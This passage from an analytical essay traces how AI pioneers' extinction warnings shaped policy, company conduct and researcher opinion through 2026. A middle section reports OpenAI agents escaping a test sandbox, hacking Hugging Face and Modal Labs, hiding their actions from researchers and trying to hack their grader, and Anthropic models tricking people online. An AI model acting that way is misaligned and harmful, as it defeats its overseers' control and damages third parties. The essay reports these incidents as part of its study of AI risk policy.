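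The British summit on AI safety is a more likely example of the researchers' influence. The day after the extinction statement, Sunak said his government was looking at the matter very carefully, and a week later he announced the summit. It took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. There, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed that the most advanced AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Britain also set up an institute to test new models.

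Some of this had begun earlier. Britain announced £100 million for a taskforce on advanced AI a week before Hinton's departure became public, and Sunak met Altman, Hassabis and Amodei six days before the statement. Sunak also wanted Britain to lead in a growing industry. ChatGPT had made AI urgent for governments and had also prompted Hinton and Bengio to reconsider, so the warnings and policies would have appeared together even if neither had caused the other.

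The release of ChatGPT does less to explain why ministers began to talk about losing control of AI. The European Union and Canada had drafted their laws before its release, and had concentrated on harms such as discrimination. The eminent scientists probably helped to draw ministers' attention to loss of control, but so did the heads of the AI companies and the groups with wealthy donors that organised the letters. Russell told TIME's Henshall that the March letter and other expressions of concern by leading scientists had made governments "receptive" to a message about safety. Although he had signed the letter himself, the order of events supports his account.

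Bengio's influence is easiest to trace in the international scientific report that governments commissioned at Bletchley, because he chaired it. Thirty countries, the European Union and the United Nations nominated advisers, and an interim version appeared in May 2024. As chairman he had to represent the views of colleagues who disagreed with him, and the report describes experts as divided on how likely a loss of control is. It gave governments a shared summary of the evidence but did not oblige them to act.

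California came closest to turning the warnings into binding law. In February 2024, state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, a bill covering models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to publish and follow a safety plan, be able to shut a model down, and take reasonable care to prevent disasters such as mass deaths or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack. Hinton and Bengio backed the bill, and in August they joined Russell and the law professor Lawrence Lessig in calling it the bare minimum for effective regulation.

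OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, as did LeCun, Ng and Fei-Fei Li, a leading AI researcher at Stanford. They argued that it would make developers responsible for what other people did with their models, and so discourage companies from releasing models openly for academics and small firms to use. After Wiener softened it, Anthropic concluded that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Both houses of the legislature passed it in August by wide margins. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September, writing that it singled out the most expensive models when smaller ones might be just as dangerous.

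The political arm of the Center for AI Safety, the group behind the extinction statement, had co-sponsored SB 1047. We don't know whether the endorsements from Hinton and Bengio won any votes. They could not outweigh opposition from large employers in the state and several of its leading Democrats, including Nancy Pelosi, particularly when other eminent researchers were advising Newsom against the bill.

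On 8 October 2024, nine days after the veto, Hinton shared the Nobel Prize in Physics with John Hopfield for their early work on neural networks. In his first interviews as a laureate he repeated his warning that AI might get out of control.

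## New institutions, resignations and calls to slow down, 2025 to December 2026

By the end of 2024, Hinton and Bengio had signed several statements and advised several governments, but the leading companies were still racing to build more powerful models. Over the next two years, Bengio started a research organisation, more than a thousand people at the AI companies asked for a way to slow down, and a few of them resigned.

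### LawZero and a proposed ban

Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, in June 2025, and handed over the scientific leadership of the institute he had built there. LawZero's researchers want to make what he calls a Scientist AI, which would estimate how likely a statement is to be true but have no goals of its own. Companies could use it to check AI agents, which carry out tasks by themselves. Before an agent acted, the Scientist AI would estimate the chance of serious harm and block the action if that chance was above a set limit.

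The limit would have to be very low. If it were one in a million, an agent that took 100,000 actions, each just under the limit, would still have about a 9.5% chance of doing serious harm at least once, assuming the risks are independent (1 − (1 − 0.000001)^100,000 ≈ 0.095). The estimates would also have to be accurate for events so rare that researchers have few examples to test them on.

LawZero began with about $30 million from donors. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), Bengio wrote that Canada and Germany had committed more than $200 million that October and that he had a plan to secure billions more. The two governments are paying for research that he designed, which shows his influence on what researchers work on more clearly than any statement he signed. But a Scientist AI would make other companies' agents safer only if those companies chose to use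 it or governments required them to.

Bengio also kept signing public statements. In October 2025 he and Hinton supported a call from the Future of Life Institute for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than any human. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that it could be built safely and the public strongly supported building it. The Center for AI Safety soon counted more than 50,000 signatures. The signatories came from across American politics and included Steve Bannon, President Trump's former chief strategist, and Susan Rice, President Obama's former national security adviser.

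The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed the 2023 extinction statement but not the call for a ban.

### Agents that broke out of their tests

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped from a locked test environment and reached the internet. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), the agents hacked into at least two other companies to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test. These included Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and Modal Labs, which rents out computing power.

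Ma (2026) reports in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* that hundreds of agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. They worked together, hid what they were doing from the researchers, and tried to hack the program that graded them. Nobody was hurt and the damage was small. Anthropic disclosed less serious incidents of its own, including some in which its models tricked people on the internet.

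The attack bears on the 2023 dispute between Hinton and Yann LeCun over whether a machine would seek power without being given the desire to. OpenAI's agents broke into other companies' computers because it helped them pass a test, and they needed no urge to dominate anyone to do this. This supports Hinton's account of the motive and shows that the limits set by the agents' designers were unreliable. It is much weaker evidence about extinction, because these agents could not have caused anything like it.

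Sam Altman said this was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and that it had forced OpenAI to pause training. The company stopped training its latest models for two weeks in August, then resumed under tighter controls. In late September it disclosed more hacks, including some that took place after it added safeguards.

### A letter from inside the companies

A week after OpenAI's disclosure, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that the companies believed they might be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately slowing such work. The statement had 1,134 signatures at its launch on 28 July, according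 to *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026), and Willison later counted 1,324.

The signatories included Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao. Unlike most people who signed the 2023 pause letter, several of them could stop training a large model, but they did not promise to. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that they did not ask for a pause either, only for the means to arrange a slowdown later. In 1974, by contrast, Paul Berg's group stopped first and worked out the rules afterwards.

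Fortune (2026) suggests that the careful wording may have been related to the government's recent treatment of the companies. Officials had used export controls to make Anthropic suspend two models for several weeks, and OpenAI had delayed the full release of one of its models.

John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, said he signed the letter to help establish "common knowledge" that the companies might need to coordinate, so that each would know the others were worried too. Whether this helps depends on what is stopping them from coordinating. Axios compares their position to a prisoner's dilemma.

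Suppose two companies each choose whether to slow down or race. If both slow down, each gets 3 points, and if both race, each gets 1. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each company does better by racing, whatever its rival does. Learning that the rival is worried doesn't change this, so only enforcement would get them both to slow down.

Now suppose both companies come to believe that racing is dangerous even for the winner, so that a company racing alone gets 2 points instead of 4. If a company thinks its rival will slow down with probability *p*, slowing down is worth 3*p* and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Slowing down is better when *p* is more than one half. A letter could then make a difference, as could inspectors who let each company see what the other was doing.

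A warning could therefore matter by convincing companies that an accident they caused would harm them too. The arrangement is more fragile with five or six companies and several countries, because a single company or country that still thinks it can win safely may be enough to restart the race, as Joliot's group was in 1939.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon was 27 and little known. According to The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026), he had spent three years working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. He worked first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, which he had considered more cautious. On 8 September he announced on X that he was leaving the industry. He wrote that neither company was behaving responsibly and that both were racing to build AI that could improve itself. He thought OpenAI's staff had not grasped how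 much was at stake. In his view Anthropic's staff had, but believed they must build it first because nobody else would be as careful.

His post drew more public attention to the subject than most statements by prizewinners had. Berkowitz (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*, says it drove the events of the week in which the AI safety debate "broke into the public consciousness".

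As an insider, Coxon knew things an outsider would not, and he may well have lost money by leaving weeks before Anthropic expected to sell shares to the public. But Nolan (2026) notes in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that several researchers had already left AI companies with similar warnings. They had been insiders too, so being an insider cannot explain why Coxon's resignation attracted so much more attention than theirs.

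Nolan points to the people at Anthropic who publicly agreed with him and stayed. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science, wrote that he saw a more than 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade. He added that the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, though he thought the risk from current models was low. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote that more senior employees tended to be more worried. Both men's statements went against their employer's interest and made it hard to dismiss Coxon as a disgruntled junior. But Hubinger and Marks had chosen to work on safety, so they were probably already more worried than most of their colleagues.

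Paul Christiano, who led the 2017 work on training AI systems with human judgements, also supported Coxon. Chivers (2026) quotes him in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* as seeing a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term".

Endorsement by eminent people cannot fully explain the reaction either, because Hinton had been giving much the same warning for three years, nearly two of them as a Nobel laureate. The hacking of Hugging Face had been public for seven weeks without causing such a reaction. The hack probably made Coxon's claim easier to believe, and his resignation gave journalists a person to write about when the subject might otherwise have faded. He also resigned days after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and on the day the company briefed reporters on a mathematical breakthrough, so people were already paying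 attention to how fast AI was improving. A single case cannot show how much each of these contributed, but it does show that people who give warnings can gain credibility from the reputations of their colleagues and employers.

### Amodei asks for a slowdown

Four days after Coxon's post, Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down. He had been more guarded in January. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) described the risks at length but warned against "doomerism", and complained that some of the least sensible people had called for extreme measures in 2023 and 2024 without the evidence to justify them. In February, Anthropic dropped its promise to halt development if it could not control the risks, arguing that less cautious companies would dominate if it stopped alone. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compared the slowness of political institutions to that of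 Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings*.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons why, by September, he wanted to slow down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. The second was that he thought a more capable group of agents, as badly aligned as those that attacked Hugging Face, could take over the internet within six to 12 months and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Both reasons concern what AI systems had begun to do, and Berkowitz thought the essay was not necessarily a response to Coxon. If Amodei's account of his own thinking is right, the technology influenced him more than any colleague's reputation did. Because he gave a time frame, everyone will be able to see whether he was right, a risk Carl Sagan also took with his prediction about Kuwait's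 oil fires.

He proposed three steps:

- each leading company gives outside evaluators continuing access much like an employee's, so that they can check its safety work and report incidents;
- companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress, with help from governments where the law makes this difficult;
- democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, bearing in mind how hard it is to check that everyone complies.

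Amodei committed Anthropic only to the first step. He wrote that he had seen little sense in slowing down in 2023 because the models were then so weak that studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. An extra year or two now, he wrote, could greatly reduce the risk. This is a fair point about laboratory research, but the signatories of the 2023 letter had wanted the time for shared safety rules and outside checks. Those measures did not depend on having stronger models to study, and they closely resemble his first two steps.

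Altman agreed the same day and promised evaluators similar access to OpenAI. Elon Musk, who sells Anthropic computing capacity but also competes with it through his own company, wrote "Dario is right". *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* (Cheng, 2026) describes a rare moment of agreement, though others were still pushing to go faster. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya objected that Amodei was arguing for stopping open-source AI and concentrating power in Anthropic.

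Amodei has a commercial interest in some of what he asks for, such as keeping advanced chips from Chinese competitors, so his words alone are weak evidence of danger. Letting outsiders watch his staff at work is better evidence that he is sincere, because it could embarrass the company and would be awkward to reverse.

In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) listed what a law might contain: compulsory risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that builds better AI, and wider powers to control the pace, including a government power to block risky training. Under the speed limit, a company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

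Such a wait would have the most effect when progress was fastest. A hypothetical company that takes six months to build each generation makes two a year, and adding two or three months to each would cut that to about 1.5 or 1.3. If AI shortened the work to one month, the company could make 12 a year, and the same wait would cut that to four or three. Companies might try to avoid the rule by improving their models in many small steps, none of which counted as "much stronger".

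Amodei still rejected a pause as infeasible and undesirable. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture". Mowshowitz, who writes widely read commentary on AI, wrote in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that the plan did not go far enough. He complained that Amodei gives no argument for his claim that careful engineering can make the risks very small. But he agreed with Amodei that a federal law should not stop states from passing stricter ones, and that companies should remain liable for harm they cause even if they follow the rules.

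### Scientists ask governments to act

Hinton privately briefed American senators on 16 September and told reporters afterwards that Congress might have only a year left to regulate AI. He had no remedy to offer in 2023, but now he proposed that independent evaluators test models for the government. According to Ma, Hinton said one argument that resonated with the senators was a comparison with the Food and Drug Administration, which checks that medicines are safe. He thought the companies' calls to slow down were better than nothing but not enough, and said regulation should work like a car's steering wheel rather than its brakes.

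The following week, *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council* went further, calling for developers to show independent experts that a system was safe before training it and again before releasing it. Bengio also wanted developers to need a licence, as drug makers and nuclear plant operators do, and liability insurance. Insurance could encourage caution if insurers charged riskier companies more, though they would have little past experience to help them price a catastrophe.

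He also rejected the companies' main excuse for not slowing down, saying, "They've told us they would slow down if they could. They can." Altman and Amodei addressed the Council too, and Bengio found their speeches very similar to his own. Bengio later recalled that the United States had offered in 1946 to put atomic weapons under international control, and that the plan had failed within a year because neither side would leave the race first. The Council's five permanent members, including the United States and China, can each veto its decisions.

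On 13 October more than 400 scientists made a narrower request. BetaKit's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator* (2026) reports that they wanted an international body to set standards for containing AI systems during tests and to record every failure. Companies would have to report each escape, and the public would eventually hear about it. Hinton and Bengio signed the letter, but it grew out of conversations between AI researchers and computer security specialists. One of them, David Lie of the University of Toronto, said they wrote it because models were breaking out of their tests.

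The biologists at Asilomar had also concentrated on containment, which made agreement easier because nobody had to settle how likely a disaster was. Likewise, a researcher who thinks talk of extinction is nonsense may still want to know how an agent got out of its test environment. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, had recently suggested an international board with a similar reporting system, so at least one government was already considering what the scientists were asking for.

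### Leaving or staying

On 8 October, between the speech and the scientists' letter, Bengio urged employees who put safety first to leave the frontier companies. Addressing researchers he had trained or who had learned from his work, he argued that the companies' safety work was not slowing the race enough, because it sometimes conflicted with their main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He did not accept that an American company had to win the race so that China or a rival would not, because he thought none of them was ready to build such systems safely.

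Bengio granted that insiders have far more information and resources than the public, but he did not address what would happen to the companies after the worried employees left. Suppose that 30 of a company's 100 researchers put safety first, and that 20 of them take his advice and leave. The share of researchers who put safety first falls from 30% to 12.5% (10 of 80). The next employees' letter would have fewer signatures, and anyone thinking of objecting in a meeting would have fewer allies. Hubinger's support for Coxon carried weight partly because Hubinger still worked at Anthropic.

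The kind of work the person does also matters. Coxon had been making models more capable, so his departure slows the race a little, at least until Anthropic replaces him. When a safety researcher leaves, the effort to make those same models safe is weakened. Bengio's argument is therefore strongest for people like Coxon. For safety researchers, it depends on whether they could do more good elsewhere, and Bengio is not a neutral judge of that because he heads an organisation that wants to hire them.

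Amodei made the opposite case in his November essay, arguing that the size of the risk depends on how people build AI and that a careful leading company can get others to follow its example. He asks new employees who joined Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz thinks this does happen, but he doubts that the benefit outweighs the harm, because a company that leads in order to set an example also pushes its rivals to move faster. He also considers even Anthropic's standards badly inadequate. Coxon had described colleagues who were resigned to the race and kept quiet, and if most of them never object, their inside knowledge does little good for anyone else.

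Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team to join METR, an independent organisation that assesses the risks of AI systems and had investigated the attack on Hugging Face. About two weeks after leaving, he wrote *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026). He thought people could build the technical means of holding AI to its present pace, but doubted that politicians would act while nobody outside the companies could see what was happening inside them. He wrote that a company could lose control of its systems without the public ever knowing. He also pointed out that companies might break competition law if they agreed among themselves to hold back.

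Benton's choice answers part of the objection to leaving, since an evaluator with an employee's access could keep much of an insider's knowledge without depending on a company salary. Amodei had named METR as an example of the evaluators he wanted. But unless the law requires such access, a company can withdraw it after an unwelcome report.

### What had changed by December 2026

Researchers became much more willing to talk publicly about extinction. In 2022 some only hinted at it, but four years later senior staff were giving percentage estimates of the risk under their own names. Coxon's and Hubinger's statements were possible partly because many others had already spoken, as the threshold model would predict. However, public statements cannot show how much private opinion had changed.

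It is harder to say what researchers were working on. LawZero had new money, and Benton and perhaps others were moving into outside evaluation. Bengio said the companies had given safety research a lower priority, while Amodei said Anthropic would redouble its efforts. Neither gave figures. The largest change in research was the growing use of AI to build better AI, which worried them both.

The companies' conduct was mixed. Pachocki wrote in September that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). His company, OpenAI, had started training a model significantly more powerful than Astra on 28 August, the same month as its two-week halt. It later scrapped Astra 6.1. Jasper Jackson wrote in Transformer that this looked like a good decision, but that OpenAI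 should not have been the one to make it. By December OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra.

| | What they said | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The industry must slow down | Dropped its promise to halt in February; began working with embedded evaluators; went on building stronger models |
| OpenAI | Agreed to slow down and to admit evaluators | Halted training for two weeks in August; scrapped one model; trained and released others |
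| American government | Trump blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerated concerns | Restricted some models; obtained voluntary promises; agreed a hotline with China |
| Canada and Germany | Canada's minister suggested an international board | Committed more than $200 million to LawZero |

Nolan thinks the companies paused training partly because of the employees' concerns. Altman said the attack on Hugging Face had forced OpenAI to pause, and his explanation is more likely because the pause came with an investigation and new controls. The embedded evaluators are a better example of pressure from researchers, who had asked for outside checks since 2023, although Amodei offered them only after the summer's incidents.

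Trump made his remark about "very negative forces" just as Amodei was calling for a slowdown, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. On 29 September Trump published an accord with promises from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, stress that the promises are voluntary. The companies agreed to internal controls, independent audits and oversight by their boards, and the White House was considering making the terms binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. Amodei welcomed the accord because it recommended steps similar to his embedded evaluators. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, thought the government was telling companies to press ahead and police themselves. Both descriptions fit, since the companies accepted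 outside checks but the accord contained no request to slow down.

Congress had passed no law regulating AI models. In September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to suspend AI development until the government created a regulator. The bill went further than Hinton or Amodei wanted.

California and the European Union had binding laws. SB 53, which California passed in 2025, was a milder successor to the bill that Newsom had vetoed. It makes large developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Newsom signed it after a panel co-led by Fei-Fei Li, who had opposed the earlier bill, recommended more openness. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 included safety rules for the most capable models, and Bengio helped lead the drafting of the safety chapter in the code that companies can follow to comply. He had more direct influence on the text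 of those rules than on anything the American government did, but the decision to have them came from European politicians.

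## Whether the warnings changed what researchers and the public think

By 2026 many more AI researchers were warning publicly that their work might end in catastrophe. Either they had become more worried, or it had become safer to say so. Anonymous surveys help to tell these explanations apart, because researchers risk very little by answering honestly.

### Researchers' answers from 2016 to 2023

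The longest series of surveys comes from AI Impacts, a research group led by Katja Grace, who also studied Szilard's secrecy campaign. For its main question about danger, the group asks researchers to suppose that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than people. Researchers then divide 100% probability among five possible long-run effects on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad" (for example, human extinction). Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues report a similar survey from 2019 in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*.

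| | 2016 | 2019 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey by | AI Impacts | Zhang and colleagues | AI Impacts | AI Impacts |
| Where respondents had published | Two leading conferences | The same two | The same two | Those two and four other venues |
| Replies | 352 | 524 | 738 | 2,778 |
| Response rate | 21% | 17% | 17% | 15% |
| Median probability of an extremely bad outcome | 5% | 2% (slightly different question) | 5% | 5% |
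| Share wanting AI safety to have higher priority | 49% | 68% | 69% | 70% |

The 2022 survey ran that summer, before ChatGPT was released. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the next survey, from October 2023, five months after Hinton left Google. The median probability that respondents gave to an extremely bad outcome did not change. The share who gave it at least a 10% chance fell from 48% to 38%, though the 2023 survey also drew on a wider range of researchers.

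A median can stay the same when some answers change, because people tend to answer in round numbers. If 40 of 100 researchers say 1%, 25 say 5% and 35 say 10% or more, 14 of those who said 1% could switch to 10% and the median would still be 5%. But a change that large would have raised the share answering 10% or more, and that share fell.

Researchers had noticed the technology's progress. In 2022 their combined forecast was a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2060, and in 2023 that date was 2047, 13 years earlier. Hinton and Bengio had also concluded that such machines would arrive much sooner than they had thought, and this alarmed them. The typical researcher's estimate of the danger did not change.

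Researchers' opinion about the priority of AI safety did change, but mostly before the warnings of 2023. The share who wanted it to have higher priority rose by 19 points between 2016 and 2019, and by only two points in the next four years. Part of the first rise may come from a change of wording, because Zhang and colleagues' 2019 survey defined safety more broadly, to include making systems more robust and trustworthy. The rest is consistent with David Krueger's recollection that safety became a respectable speciality from about 2016. Stuart Russell's campaign and the open letter of 2015 could have contributed to that change.

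The warnings of 2023 seem to have changed what researchers were willing to say more than what they believed. The typical researcher already privately gave an outcome as bad as extinction a 5% chance in 2016, when people who raised the subject at conferences could still expect mockery. Granovetter's threshold model, in which people act once enough others have, can explain how researchers might speak more openly without changing their beliefs.

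### How far to trust the surveys

About 85% of the researchers whom AI Impacts contacted in 2023 did not reply. Grace defends the method in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The group wrote individually to about 20,000 people, described the subject only as "the future of AI progress", and paid respondents. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% finished the survey, so few people can have quit when extinction came up. Researchers who said they had thought little or very little about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%.

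This is good evidence that safety campaigners did not produce the 5% figure by answering in large numbers. It does less to rule out that researchers who find the subject silly stayed away, and Grace knows of a few who did. Even a small difference in reply rates can change the median. Suppose 40 of every 100 researchers would answer 5% or more and 60 would answer less. If 20% of the first group and 12% of the second reply, the survey gets 8 answers of 5% or more for every 7.2 lower ones. The median answer would then be at least 5%, although most researchers would have given a lower one.

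The comparison between years is more reliable than the 5% itself, because a bias that stays the same cancels out. Response bias could have hidden a real increase in worry only if unworried researchers had become more willing to reply in 2023.

Zhang and colleagues found that people who answered their survey tended to have a lower h-index (a measure of how much a researcher has published and how often others cite that work) than those who did not, and were more likely to work in universities. If the same is true of the other surveys, they underrepresent eminent researchers and company staff, who have the most influence over the field.

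The wording of the survey questions also matters. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported criticism of how AI Impacts framed them. In 2023, some respondents were asked for the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, and their median estimate was 5%. Others were asked for the chance of this happening because people could not control AI, and their median was 10%. These estimates are certainly rough, because the outcome can't be more likely to happen through loss of control than from all causes combined.

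A team at University College London got a different impression by asking more than 4,000 researchers an open question, "What worries you most about AI?" (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026, *What are AI researchers worried about?*). In its own summary, Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, the team says the survey suggests they are not. AI Impacts puts the survey's response rate at 4%, which makes it less representative than its size suggests. But the two results are compatible, because a researcher can give extinction a 5% chance when asked about it and still think first of false information or lost jobs when asked what worries them most. The open question is probably the better guide to what researchers will choose to work on.

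### Researchers since 2023

AI Impacts ran a fourth survey in 2024 but had not published the results by October 2025. Without them, nobody can extend the comparison to cover Hinton's Nobel prize or the events of 2026. Newer surveys have different respondents and questions.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-round survey of 272 experts in late 2025. It used the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. For 18 of 24 kinds of risk, the experts estimated at least a 10% chance of a catastrophe within five years if governments and companies carried on as usual. For AI systems with dangerous capabilities, such as designing weapons or deceiving people, they estimated 21.5%. With practical safeguards in place, their estimates for five kinds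 of risk were still above 10%.

These numbers are far higher than the 5% of 2023, but they don't show that experts had grown more worried. A catastrophe in this study could be a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, and a single bad hurricane can cause $100 billion in damage. The panel included many specialists in AI policy and risk. Saeri and colleagues also report averages, which a few very high answers can raise without affecting the median. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, one question about extinction had a median answer of 5% and an average of 16.2%.

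Surveying the same people each time avoids the problem of changing samples, and the Forecasting Research Institute does this with a standing panel of AI scientists, executives, economists and skilled forecasters. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that in April and May 2026 the panel expected AI to have a larger impact than it had expected nine months earlier. The panel answered before OpenAI's agents escaped from their tests and before Jacob Coxon resigned, so neither event can explain the change. But a larger impact may be good or bad. The institute asked about harm in its next round, described in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage.

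By the autumn of 2026, support for restraint was common among researchers. Sandle (2026) reports in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of those surveyed wanted to slow or stop the development of the most advanced AI. Because the survey measured opinion only once, it can't show when or why they came to this view.

An academic who attended a meeting on AI safety that October gives one possible reason in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026). University researchers had long avoided speculation because earlier generations had ruined the field's reputation by promising too much. Now AI could do so much that little was left to speculate about, and researchers struggled to find a task they felt sure would long remain beyond it. Some colleagues said that AI would soon surpass people at every cognitive task, yet seemed to live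 as before. This is one person's impression, but it suggests that researchers can change their beliefs without changing their work.

### What persuades researchers

In 2022 Vael Gates and Collin Burns asked 28 machine learning researchers to rate several introductions to AI safety by how much they liked them, agreed with them and found them informative. The researchers saw the authors' names. They preferred technical pieces written by other machine learning researchers and disliked philosophical ones. Jacob Steinhardt, a co-author of "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", was rated highest, and Russell, who was much more famous, was rated in the middle.

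The result fits Krueger's account of young researchers who listened to people in their own speciality. But Steinhardt's essays hardly mentioned extinction, so the researchers may have preferred them because they made more modest claims. A talk by Gates, who was not an AI researcher, also did well, although it was largely about extinction. The researchers may also have liked what they read without changing their minds.

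Severin Field tried to measure persuasion more directly by asking 111 people who worked on or studied machine learning how much they agreed with nine statements about AI (*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, 2025). About 77% thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% thought such risks were generally overstated.

Their answers tended to fall into two clusters. One group saw AI as a tool that its owners can always switch off, while the other expected advanced AI to develop drives of its own, such as self-preservation. The people who saw AI as a tool knew less about safety research. Only 21% of all respondents knew much about instrumental convergence, the technical name for Hinton's point that gaining control helps with almost any goal. Scalable oversight is the study of how to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors.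 Among people familiar with it, 15% thought we could always just turn a misbehaving AI off, compared with 41% of the rest.

The evidence is weak for Field's suggestion that much scepticism comes from not knowing the arguments, though it may be true of some researchers. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with the belief that the risks are overstated, which accounts for only about 5% of the variation in answers (0.23² ≈ 0.05). People who already worry about the risks could also be more likely to read about them. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from the fellowship that funded Field's study.

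Field then randomly assigned each participant one of four passages to read. One was by Russell, one was a well-known warning about several technologies by the computer scientist Bill Joy, and one was a vivid forecast by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee. The fourth, included for comparison, was a magazine article about AI that did not mention extinction. Participants then rated the nine statements again. They found Russell's passage the most convincing, but their opinions barely changed, and Field found no significant difference between the passages.

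The experiment was too small to show that Russell had no effect. Only 87 people got past the reading, or about 22 for each passage, and their answers had a standard deviation of about 1.2 points on a five-point scale. With groups that small, the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if Russell's readers ended up at least about one point away from the others (2.8 × 1.2 × √(2/22) ≈ 1.0). A five-minute reading can't be expected to change answers that much. If the true difference had been a third of a point, the experiment would have had roughly a one in six chance of detecting it.

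To find the source of the disagreement, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to break guests' arguments in interviews from a popular podcast into their premises. On extinction, guests disagreed mainly about forecasts and what causes what, and seldom about values. For example, Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy both regard extinction as unacceptable and agree about what AI can do now, but they disagree about how fast it will improve and whether people could recover from a failure.

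Podcast guests are not typical researchers, but this is encouraging for anyone who hopes evidence will settle the matter. The 2022 and 2023 surveys showed that new evidence can change forecasts of when human-level machines will arrive. A warning from an eminent colleague might also change forecasts, but in 2023 researchers could see that LeCun disagreed with Hinton and Bengio.

### Newcomers and experts at Harvard

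In March 2026 about 180 people went to a talk at Harvard by Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He spoke for 13 minutes, then answered objections from Greg Kestin, a Harvard physics teacher, and questions from the audience. Just before and just after the event, 89 people answered a question about the chance of AI causing extinction or permanent loss of human power if companies carried on largely unimpeded. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares their answers.

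The average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people raised theirs, six lowered it and 54 stayed where they were.

| How much people had already heard about the arguments | Number | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
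| "Expert level" | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Newcomers started with much the same estimates as everyone else, so their starting point doesn't explain why they moved more. The arguments were probably new to them, while people who knew the subject well had already taken them into account. The ten experts were self-described, and the fall in their average comes from only two of them.

The study has no comparison group, and one of its two authors was the speaker. Some people may have given higher answers because they had just heard for an hour that the danger was grave, and nobody checked later whether the change lasted. The audience was also unusual, since 93% of the 89 respondents agreed beforehand with the 2023 extinction statement, compared with 70% of American voters in a July 2023 poll and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in 2024. If the pattern is real, though, it helps explain why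 the AI researchers of 2023 hardly changed their minds, as many of them had already formed a view.

### Which warnings the public responds to

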